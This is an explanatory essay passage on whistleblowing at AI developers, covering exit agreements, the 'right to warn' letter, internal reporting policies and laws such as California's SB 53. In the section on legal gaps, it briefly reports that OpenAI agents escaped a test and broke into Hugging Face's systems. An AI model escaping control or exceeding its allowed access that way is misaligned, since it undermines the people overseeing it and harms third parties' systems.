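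The agreements also undermined Hirschman's argument for resigning and then opposing a public evil from outside. OpenAI was asking people who had just given up their influence inside the company to give up their influence outside it too.

### What other developers ask of their staff

Anthropic had used non-disparagement agreements too. In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that the company had offered at least one employee a lot of money to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied there in July that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had routinely put them into severance agreements and some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had started removing them in June because they conflicted with its mission.

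McCandlish also said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. A promise not to enforce a contract is weaker than a release from it, and a former employee might wonder whether a complaint about the company's lobbying counted as a safety concern.

Severance pay is extra money, so an employee who turns it down keeps everything she has earned. This makes Anthropic's practice much easier to defend than OpenAI's. In the example, however, a payment for silence could produce the same result as a penalty for speech. An offer of 6 to anyone who leaves and says nothing would raise the payoff of leaving quietly from −3 to 3, above the 1 for leaving loudly. The employee would be better off, but the public would still not get the warning.

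Companies have also changed how soon equity vests. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI used to make new staff wait a year for their first instalment, cut this to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December, partly so that people would take risks without fear of being dismissed before they had earned any equity. At Anthropic the wait is six months, according to Jacob Coxon, who left after four and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had forfeited everything. A shorter wait makes it cheaper to leave early, and it means that somebody who leaves after a few months may already hold shares in the company she wants to criticise.

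Andrew Ho was in that position when he left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. He had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until the company went public and a further waiting period, known as a lockup, ended. In an interview for *I'm just stuck* (Roytburg, 2026), he called the shares a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He had still said online that AI companies were overvalued and urged his former colleagues to sell if they could.

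Ho's posts drew hundreds of thousands of views and could only have hurt the price of his own shares, so the continuing hold does not silence everyone. But he was criticising the companies' finances, which probably offends an employer less than accusing it of recklessness. If he couldn't sell in a tender offer anyway, he also had little to lose by annoying the people who decide who takes part. A stock market listing should weaken the hold for everyone else, because former employees can sell without the company's permission once the lockup ends.

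Google DeepMind's staff have always had this advantage, since Alphabet's shares trade publicly. But Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the company had barred some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year after they stopped work, while still paying them. California, where most of the other leading developers are based, enforces almost no such bans. This is one reason lawyers told CNBC that OpenAI might face legal challenges for giving worse terms to former staff who worked at competitors. The terms penalised them for taking jobs that the company could not forbid.

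A one-year ban on joining competitors delays a researcher's move but doesn't make it very expensive, because the salary continues. It may still weaken a researcher's threat to resign, since a year is a long time away from such a fast-moving field. A worried researcher who wants to move to a university or a charity may not mind the ban, depending on how the contract defines a competitor. Google DeepMind has published little about what former employees may say, so it is hard to compare it with OpenAI and Anthropic on that point.

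### Do people say more when silence clauses weaken?

The best evidence on this comes from outside AI. After the #MeToo movement, California, Illinois and New Jersey passed laws that stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to conceal unlawful conduct such as sexual harassment. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2021), the economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied how these laws affected reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers anonymously.

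After the laws changed, workers in those states posted more negative reviews, compared with workers elsewhere, and were more likely to mention harassment. They also became less likely to withhold details about themselves. Employers would have struggled to identify most reviewers even before the change, so the contracts had apparently discouraged people who ran little risk of a lawsuit.

This suggests that OpenAI's former staff may have kept quiet about more than a court would have required, but it can't show how much more. The state laws dealt with illegal behaviour, and a company that cuts its safety testing may not be breaking any law. A Glassdoor review also takes ten minutes and can be anonymous, whereas a researcher with a serious warning about AI usually has to give her name to be believed. She may fear for her career and her friendships even when no contract stops her from speaking.

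The economists' title refers to the harm that one person's silence does to others. A worker who takes money to keep quiet about a bad employer gains from the bargain, but the next person to apply there knows less than she should. Good employers lose too, because applicants can't tell them apart from bad ones. An AI developer that treats its critics well has the same problem, since its former employees' silence would be more reassuring if everybody knew they were free to speak.

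### The case for silence clauses

Companies have good reasons to restrict what former staff can say, since an AI developer's unreleased methods are valuable and a rival or foreign government could misuse them. In the LessWrong discussion of Kokotajlo's refusal, one user said he had signed at least three non-disclosure agreements with OpenAI, including one to attend an event and one to give a talk, and saw nothing wrong with them. He thought non-disparagement agreements were a far bigger problem, especially secret ones, because people may take the signer's silence as approval. Another user replied that even ordinary confidentiality agreements make people so nervous about what is allowed that they say almost nothing.

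Protecting secrets therefore justifies a confidentiality agreement, but not a ban on criticising work the company has already published. OpenAI also cited the need for secrecy to defend its separate sales for people at competitors. It said the law required it to give everyone in a tender offer the same information, which had included details of unannounced negotiations with Microsoft. The worry was reasonable, but OpenAI let those people back into the ordinary sales within weeks of the complaints, so it evidently considered the risk acceptable.

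A company may also fear unfair attacks. A former employee with a grudge can do a lot of damage, and the company may be unable to answer her without revealing confidential details about her or its products. Defamation law offers some protection against false statements of fact but much less against harsh opinions, and cases are slow and often draw more attention to the accusation. But a ban on all criticism also prevents fair criticism, and a large AI company can easily get newspapers to print its reply.

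Silence clauses can help two sides end a dispute. An employee who thinks her manager treated her badly may be happy to take a payment and move on, particularly if the company promises not to criticise her either. This argument is good when the dispute mainly concerns the employee and the company, but weaker when she knows about a danger to other people, who have no part in the agreement and receive none of the money.

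Another defence is that such pressure is common. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" over share sales, but that many other private companies did the same. Threatening vested equity was much rarer. Larry Albukerk, who helps technology workers sell shares in private companies, thought that treating employees who leave as opponents was bad for morale, since everyone eventually leaves.

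A developer can protect its secrets without most of the powers that OpenAI gave itself. It could keep a confidentiality agreement that says clearly what it covers, show new staff the exit papers before they join, and promise in writing that criticism will never affect anyone's right to sell equity. Vox called for such a promise in May 2024. OpenAI's equal sales limits went some way towards it, but employees deciding whether it is safe to criticize the company must still judge how far they trust it to keep rules that it can change.

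## What did the "right to warn" letter ask for, and what have companies granted?

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), asking companies to let staff warn about AI's risks without being punished for it. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had begun releasing former staff from its ban on criticism.

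Eleven of the signers were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signer still working at an AI developer. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

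The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders don't about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. The companies had only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with the public. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the company that might be causing the problem. The signers wrote that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help much because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

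The "right to warn" letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles. Each would either make it less risky for employees to voice concerns or make it more likely that someone with power hears them.

### Freedom to criticise

The signers' first principle was that a company should not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". This covers more than the clawback threat OpenAI had just withdrawn, because it would also bar a company from excluding a critic from a tender offer even if she kept her shares.

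The principle makes it easier to speak up outside the company, mainly for people who have left. It would remove the kind of penalty that made a loud exit the employee's worst option in the invented payoff example.

Companies have come closer to accepting this request than any of the others. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it had non-disparagement terms only in mutual agreements. It was answering a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, and the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reproduces the answer. Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the rules it sets itself for managing catastrophic risks, that no non-disparagement clause will stop anyone from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clause exists. Google DeepMind told the institute that some of its agreements could limit public disclosure of safety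 concerns, but not reports to regulators or within the company.

Meta has enforced a ban on criticism. It obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta says she broke an agreement she signed when she left. The dispute isn't about catastrophic risks from AI, but a worried AI researcher at Meta might still take it as a warning.

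### An anonymous way to report

The signers also wanted a "verifiably anonymous" process for current and former employees to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Anonymity makes speaking up inside the company less risky, because managers can't easily punish someone they can't identify. A report that bypasses managers and goes to the board is also more likely to succeed.

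In the payoff example, the effort and friction of arguing inside lowered the employee's payoff by 2, and she had a 4% chance of success. If anonymity reduced that loss to 0.5, arguing inside would be worth −0.5, and she would still prefer a loud exit, worth 1. If reaching the board also doubled her chance to 8%, arguing inside would be worth 3.5 and she would stay. With these figures, reaching the board matters more than anonymity. Anonymity also may not hide her identity if only three people knew about the test she is complaining about.

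#### OpenAI

OpenAI introduced an anonymous reporting line, the "Integrity Line", in April 2024, before the letter came out, according to a statement by OpenAI (2026). That October it became the first leading developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, the three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024). It published a much longer version, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), in January 2026. Staff can report in writing or orally, and compliance officers can ask them questions without learning who they are.

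The AI whistleblower group AIWI called the new version of OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any leading developer's. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI welcomed the new deadlines, under which OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days.

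But those deadlines appear only in the policy's section on misconduct, such as fraud or harassment. OpenAI handles AI safety concerns separately. Compliance officers discuss the concern with experts and may decide that the right people are already dealing with it as a business or policy decision. They may instead pass it to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation". The policy also gives employees no direct route to the board committee, although OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute two months earlier that board members could receive reports.

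#### Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy that covered only suspected breaches of the RSP. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the RSP, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports about that officer went to the company's president. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) posted a version that added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Under the RSP, staff can now choose who receives their report, but a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. The board also gets quarterly updates on all reports, whether or not Anthropic found them justified.

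An employee can't use a channel for reporting breaches of the RSP to complain that the RSP is too weak. Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute criticised the company for retreating from earlier commitments to pause. An employee could not have reported the rewrite as a breach, however dangerous she thought it was. She could have used the company's general forum for suggesting safety improvements, but in its summary of reporting channels, Anthropic (2026) describes only the RSP channel as anonymous.

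#### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

These three companies had still not published whistleblowing policies in January 2026, according to AIWI. *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, in The Information, reports that one company, which AIWI has not named, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after it launched a campaign in 2025 for companies to publish their policies.

Google considers its public code of conduct a whistleblowing policy, but the Future of Life Institute doesn't. In the 2025 survey, Google DeepMind said its internal rules require it to acknowledge reports within seven days and give a final answer within 90, and allow staff to go to regulators if it misses these deadlines. Yet the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google 0 out of 10 for prompt acknowledgement and 2 for timely feedback. Outsiders can't tell which account is right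 without seeing the policy.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Meta's code of conduct links to a reporting line and mentions a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the public can't read that policy. xAI said its policy covers only violations of the law. That excludes most of what worried the letter's signers, who had complained that the law didn't yet address the risks.

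### Open criticism by people who stay

The signers' third request was for a "culture of open criticism", in which current and former staff could raise concerns about risk with the public as well as with the board, regulators or an independent organisation, as long as they protected trade secrets. This would make it easier for employees to speak publicly without resigning, as Evan Hubinger did when he backed Jacob Coxon's warning about Anthropic.

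Companies can promise to change a contract more easily than they can promise a culture. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all tell staff that they forbid retaliation. OpenAI's broad definition includes isolating someone or singling them out for negative treatment, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An employee who gets a bad review after raising a concern would therefore have to show that the feedback wasn't honest. AIWI warns that such promises usually give staff no rights they can enforce in court beyond those the law already provides. American technology companies generally reserve the right to dismiss people at will.

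OpenAI lets staff report to outside authorities, including Congress, without telling the company first. This meets the part of the letter's request that concerns regulators. The permission doesn't cover journalists or independent researchers, though OpenAI acknowledges in an appendix for the European Union that the law there sometimes protects public disclosure.

A Google DeepMind engineer has told a British employment tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google disputes his account and denies that it fired him for his opinions.

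### Going public as a last resort

The boldest request was that companies not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signers accepted that nobody should reveal more than necessary, and that staff should try an adequate anonymous process first once one existed. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go public.

This would make it safer for employees to take evidence outside the company, and could also help those who argue inside. In the game theory models of exit and voice, a company that prefers to ignore a complaint gives way only if it fears losing the employee who made it. If she could safely publish an alarming test result, managers would have a reason to listen even if they didn't mind losing her.

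In the 2025 survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose an answer that seems to grant this request. They said they broadly protect staff who take a serious concern outside the company, such as to journalists, when internal channels fail. The institute gave all three full marks for protecting public disclosure.

OpenAI's other statements don't support its answer. The note it added to the survey mentioned only government agencies that enforce the law. Two months later, OpenAI said it still forbade revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects, citing national security as a reason. Its policy lists media leaks as an example of misconduct. Anthropic also said that its agreements contained no confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. That is a strong statement, but not an explicit promise that a researcher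 could publish a confidential test result and keep her job.

### Objections to the letter

The technology newsletter Platformer complained that the letter gave few specifics. The signers did not describe any incident in which a company had ignored a warning, so readers couldn't judge how badly the existing channels worked. The signers could reply that they were asking for permission to give specifics. Saunders gave specifics three months later, when he told a Senate subcommittee about OpenAI's weak security. Still, the signers could probably have described a case in general terms without revealing a secret, which would have made the letter more persuasive.

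Some people worry more about what staff might reveal. A researcher who publishes a test in which a model helped to design a pathogen could give away part of the design, and details about a company's security could help someone steal its models. The signers dealt with this by making publication a last resort, but each employee would have to decide whether other processes had failed, and one who had only lost an argument might sincerely believe they had. An independent body that could examine the evidence in private would make this mistake less likely, which is a good reason for companies to accept that part of the letter.

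OpenAI, Anthropic and others also lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they might expose trade secrets, according to The Information, though Anthropic endorsed a California law with such protections in September 2025. The argument is much weaker against a right to tell a regulator or the company's own board, since both are unlikely to publish what they learn.

A company's own hotline may not be enough. OpenAI's was already running in the spring of 2024, but an employee who used it then was trusting a company that might later threaten her equity to keep her quiet.

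As evidence that internal reporting is dangerous, AIWI also notes that in 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC, the US financial regulator, the employee had first reported internally. But about three quarters of the people who won awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme had also reported internally first, and if most whistleblowers do so, most victims of retaliation will have done so too. A company also can't easily punish an employee for reporting to a regulator if it doesn't know about the report. The figures are a good reason to see a lawyer early, as AIWI advises, but they don't show how likely an internal report is to lead to retaliation.

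A more fundamental objection is that an employee can judge a decision too risky without accusing anyone of misconduct. An investigator can establish whether a manager embezzled money, but there may be nothing to investigate when a manager releases a model that one researcher considers too dangerous and another considers safe. OpenAI's policy reflects this view. The company asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent and after real debate, and tells them that disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong.

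The law already protects some judgements of this kind. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) points to statutes covering federal employees who reasonably believe they have found "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and railway workers who report hazardous conditions in good faith. A track inspector, for example, doesn't have to prove that a train would have crashed. Similarly, the letter's signers asked for protection for people who raise concerns. A company could grant this without agreeing to act on every concern, though it would still have to spend time on mistaken warnings.

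### How a channel becomes a safety valve

In his 1970 book, Hirschman warned that managers who want to keep their freedom of action may let members voice complaints without changing anything in response. He was thinking of the tame dissenters of the Vietnam years, such as George Ball, but the same could happen with a reporting line.

Suppose a researcher reports that her company released a model after too little testing. A compliance officer asks the people who run releases, who say that senior managers considered the problem and decided to go ahead. The officer tells the researcher that the review is over. Everybody has followed the procedure, and she may feel that she has done her duty. If she later goes to a newspaper, the company can reply that it listened to her and investigated.

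The employee's own feelings could change her decision. In the payoff example, an anonymous report with a 4% chance of success was worth −0.5 to her. If reporting also reduced her discomfort at staying from 4 to 2, the report would be worth 1.5. She would then stay instead of making a loud exit, even though the company would be no more likely to change its mind.

A confidential channel can also keep dissenters from finding each other. If ten people separately report the same fear, each may think she is the only one. A memo to the whole company or a signed letter would have brought them together, and a company that could ignore any one of them might have had to take all ten seriously.

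#### Guarding against it

The most important safeguard is that reports go to someone who doesn't answer to the people whose decision is in question. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models and also receives reports that the company has broken its policy. Staff can report to another executive instead, but the policy guarantees a recipient on the board only when a report concerns the officer's own conduct. It doesn't guarantee this for reports about the chief executive, who normally shares the final decision on whether the company's risks are acceptable.

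The company should also have to answer by a deadline and give reasons. An employee who hears nothing for six months can't tell whether the board is debating her report or nobody has read it. A reasoned refusal would at least show her how much influence she has, which would help her decide whether to stay. If someone reports a safety concern anonymously, OpenAI promises to tell them when it has finished its review, but it sets no deadline. AIWI also noted that the policy doesn't mention the monthly updates that California law requires for some reports.

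Finally, she needs somewhere else to take her report if the answer is unconvincing, because otherwise the first person to receive it can end the matter. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute scored companies out of 10 on these features.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent recipient | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Separate route for reports about executives | 7 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
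| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right to appeal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average for the whole policy | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

These scores predate Anthropic's published policy and OpenAI's revised one. They also partly reflect what companies said about rules that outsiders couldn't read, which helps explain how Google came top without publishing a policy. But AIWI found no appeals process in OpenAI's 2026 version either.

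The letter's signers wanted staff to be able to take a concern to an independent organisation with expertise in AI, but neither OpenAI's policy nor the RSP allows this. Anthropic has begun to build something that could be adapted for the purpose. In some circumstances it must show outside reviewers its reports on the risks of its models, with almost nothing removed, and the reviewers may publish their criticism as long as they don't reveal its secrets. It also promises to give at least 200 employees the unredacted reports. If those employees could take their doubts to the reviewers, they could appeal to an outside body without leaking.

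Companies could also publish what happens to the reports they receive. AIWI is campaigning for them to release figures such as the number of reports and retaliation complaints, and the share of whistleblowers who later left. Anthropic has promised to monitor how well its RSP reporting policy works, but AIWI's *AI Companies* page lists no leading developer that publishes such results. If a company disclosed that it had received 40 safety concerns in a year and changed nothing after any of them, its staff would have good reason to suspect that the channel existed only to let them vent.

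## What does the law protect when an AI employee speaks?

An AI developer can change its own reporting policy at any time, but it must obey whistleblower laws, which forbid employers from punishing people for reporting certain kinds of problems to certain recipients. A researcher whose company has dismissed her warning therefore needs to know whether the law covers both what she wants to say and whom she wants to tell.

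### When the danger is legal

The "right to warn" letter criticizes ordinary whistleblower law for focusing on illegal conduct. That focus works well for an accountant who finds forged invoices, but less well for a researcher worried about a model that is legal to release.

The United States has no general law protecting whistleblowers at private companies. Federal protections for private-sector workers mostly cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, and usually don't cover warnings about AI (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The law that protects federal employees who report substantial and specific dangers doesn't cover anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic.

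Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that the company's agents might escape a test and break into Hugging Face's systems, as they later did. It is unclear whether any law would have protected her if she had warned a government agency.

Legislators can close this gap by protecting warnings about serious dangers even when no one has broken the law, or by making more of the dangerous conduct illegal, so that ordinary whistleblower law covers reports of it. California has done some of both.

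### California's two levels of protection

California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They may not make materially false statements about how well they are following it.

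These duties help whistleblowers because California's general whistleblower law already protected any employee who reported a breach of the law. If a large developer promises a safety test in its framework and then skips it, any employee can now report that as a breach. The same applies if a developer fails to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that employees can also, for the first time, report a company's misleading claims about its framework, though only to the authorities.

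A smaller group can also report a danger that breaks no law. The law calls them "covered employees" and defines them as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this definition probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to the few who deal with catastrophic risks. An engineer who trains models and happens to notice something alarming may not qualify. Contractors, whom companies often hire to test models, don't qualify.

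*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to the bill narrowed the group it would protect. An analysis for the California Assembly lists two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, among the bill's opponents.

#### How much danger is enough?

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. A fall in share value doesn't count as property damage.

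The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must cause it by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

These conditions leave out some serious dangers. A researcher's warning that criminals will direct a model to attack hospital computers may not qualify, because humans would be in charge of the attack. LawAI notes that a model might also threaten hundreds of lives in separate incidents without meeting the definition. Nobody can say confidently whether an untested model would injure 40 people or 60, so an employee may stay silent because she can't tell whether the law would protect her.

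#### Whom can she tell?

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a problem to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate it. She doesn't have to go to her manager first. Telling an independent researcher or a journalist doesn't count, and a memo to the whole company might not either, since most of its readers have no such authority.

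Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the person who made a report each month on their investigation, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director whom it accuses. These requirements do more than most voluntary policies to prevent a report from being ignored.

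SB 53 lets an employee use the anonymous channel if she honestly believes there is a danger, but it protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause to believe it. If her evidence is weak and a manager works out who she is and retaliates, she may have no claim under SB 53, even if she was sincere.

The law also bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but not contracts that stop them from criticising the company in public. OpenAI's old exit agreement could therefore have satisfied this part of SB 53 with a clause allowing reports to the authorities. Daniel Kokotajlo would still have had to choose between keeping his equity and being free to speak to a newspaper.

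Employers must tell covered employees about their rights by displaying a notice at work or writing to them every year. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, counts this requirement among the law's useful features. It should help employees who stay silent because they don't know what they are allowed to report.

### New York and Europe

New York's general whistleblower law protects employees, former employees and contractors who warn about conduct by their employer that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if that conduct is legal. The law doesn't require 50 possible casualties, and LawAI notes that serious harm to one person can be enough. An employee normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body. If the employer retaliates, a court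 can order it to reinstate her and give her lost pay.

New York also has a law for advanced AI, the RAISE Act, whose transparency duties closely resemble SB 53's. The state protects whistleblowers mainly through its general whistleblower law, which covers reports of danger and reports that a company has broken the RAISE Act. An engineer in a developer's Manhattan office may therefore have better protection than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

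The European Union has mostly taken the second approach, making risky conduct illegal. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce the serious risks they pose. A developer that skips an important test may be breaking the law even if it never promised to run it.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, extended this protection to reports about AI from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the act's rules on high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, but not its whistleblower protection. That month the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reporting breaches anonymously.

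The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. Unlike SB 53, it also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. This could matter in the San Francisco area, where LawAI says both members of a couple often work in AI. If an employee reports a breach and then suffers harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for another good reason.

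The directive can protect someone who goes to the press. She must normally have reported the breach to the authorities first and received no appropriate response in time. She can skip this step if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, or that the authorities would probably retaliate against her or fail to deal with the breach.

The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it is much more useful to a researcher in Paris than to one in California. Google DeepMind's staff in London depend on British law, which protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger. Like the directive, it allows disclosure to the press under strict conditions.

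### The federal bill

Six US senators, three from each party, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors throughout the country, whether or not they work on safety. It would protect reports of breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal advanced AI, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger.

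The disclosures the bill would protect include those made to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress and people inside the company who could deal with the problem. It would forbid retaliation both during employment and after someone leaves. If a company shut a former employee out of a tender offer because she had written to a senator, she could argue that the exclusion was illegal. No contract could take these rights away, including one that required private arbitration before she could seek relief.

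The bill's biggest weakness may be its condition that the company failed to respond appropriately to a danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, say that no other federal whistleblower law has this condition. An employee might have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had dealt with it badly. The company could cite almost anything it had done, such as holding a meeting about the problem, as a response.

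The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a statement from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chair in support of the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version had become law by August 2026.

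The Great American AI Act, a rival discussion draft in the House of Representatives, could leave some employees worse off. It would protect only people who report breaches of federal law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that this adds little, because state laws, including California's, already protect such reports.

For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI development. Several commentators think these would include SB 53. If a court agreed and applied the override to all of SB 53, covered employees in California could lose their right to report dangers that break no law, with nothing to replace it. One of the draft's sponsors has signalled she may be willing to strengthen its whistleblower section.

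### The securities complaint about OpenAI

US securities law deals more directly with attempts to silence employees. An SEC rule forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the agency. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break the rule, even without proof that the threat stopped a particular report. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made departing employees give up their right to whistleblower awards.

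In July 2024 a group of whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI had broken the same rule. They alleged that its agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before sharing information with federal authorities. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such reports.

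More than two years later, no outcome of the complaint is publicly known. The SEC normally investigates in private and may close a case without announcing it, so the lack of news doesn't show that it cleared OpenAI. Grassley was still concerned about such contracts when he introduced his bill in 2025. In his announcement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, he blamed AI companies' exit and non-disclosure agreements for discouraging people from going to the government.

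Even if the SEC enforced its rule strictly, most safety warnings would fall outside it. Skipping a test for dangerous capabilities isn't in itself a securities offence, though it could become one if the company told investors that it had run the test. An employee worried about public safety would therefore have to argue that the company had deceived its shareholders to get the SEC's protection.

### A skipped test

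Suppose a researcher works for a large AI developer in San Francisco that has just released a new model. She believes the company skipped a test of whether the model could help someone make a dangerous virus. She could tell her manager, a regulator or a journalist.

If an employee tells her manager that the company skipped a safety test, her protection depends on whether the company's published framework required the test. If it did, skipping the test broke SB 53, and California's general whistleblower law protects her whatever her job is. If it didn't, she is protected only if she is a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the danger is catastrophic. Reasonable cause may be hard to show, because the best evidence would have come from the skipped test.

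The same conditions apply if she goes to the Attorney General, but even if the law protects her fully, the model may stay on sale. LawAI says the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene where a company hasn't broken the law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

If she tells a journalist, SB 53 does not protect that disclosure. The company could dismiss her for leaking and perhaps sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. An earlier report to the Attorney General would still be protected, but talking to the journalist would give the company a separate reason to dismiss her.

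The table shows how she would fare under each set of rules, assuming that it applied to her job.

| Rules | Manager | Regulator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, company broke its framework | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| California, no law broken | Only a covered employee who reasonably fears a catastrophe | Same condition | Not protected |
| New York's general law | Protected if she reasonably believes the danger is substantial and specific | Same, usually after trying to tell her employer | Not protected |
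| EU, if skipping the test broke the AI Act | Protected | Protected | Only if the authorities fail to act, or in special cases such as imminent danger |
| Proposed federal act | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately to a danger | Same condition; includes Congress | Not protected |
| SEC rule against impeding reports | Not covered | Only the SEC, about a possible securities breach | Not covered |

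American law makes it safer to stay and object internally than to object in public. It gives the least protection to someone who has resigned and wants to explain why. She no longer has a job to lose, so whether she can speak freely depends mainly on her contracts and on who controls her equity.

Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Federal employees already have a similar protection that AI researchers lack, though Gitau and colleagues call such protection unprecedented in the United States. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to remove marshals from some overnight flights despite a hijacking threat. The government later fired him. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that he could claim whistleblower protection because no statute had specifically prohibited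 his disclosure.

### What is legal protection worth?

A protected employee can still be fired and have to sue to get her job back. SB 53 makes such a case easier to win. If she shows that her report was probably one of the reasons she was fired, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her even without the report. This matters because the company usually has another explanation, as in the disputes over OpenAI's dismissals.

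OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak. SB 53 doesn't protect anyone for giving information to an outside safety organisation. But if the researchers could show that qualifying warnings to their managers had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them for the leak alone. A company that had overlooked similar leaks by less outspoken staff might struggle to prove this.

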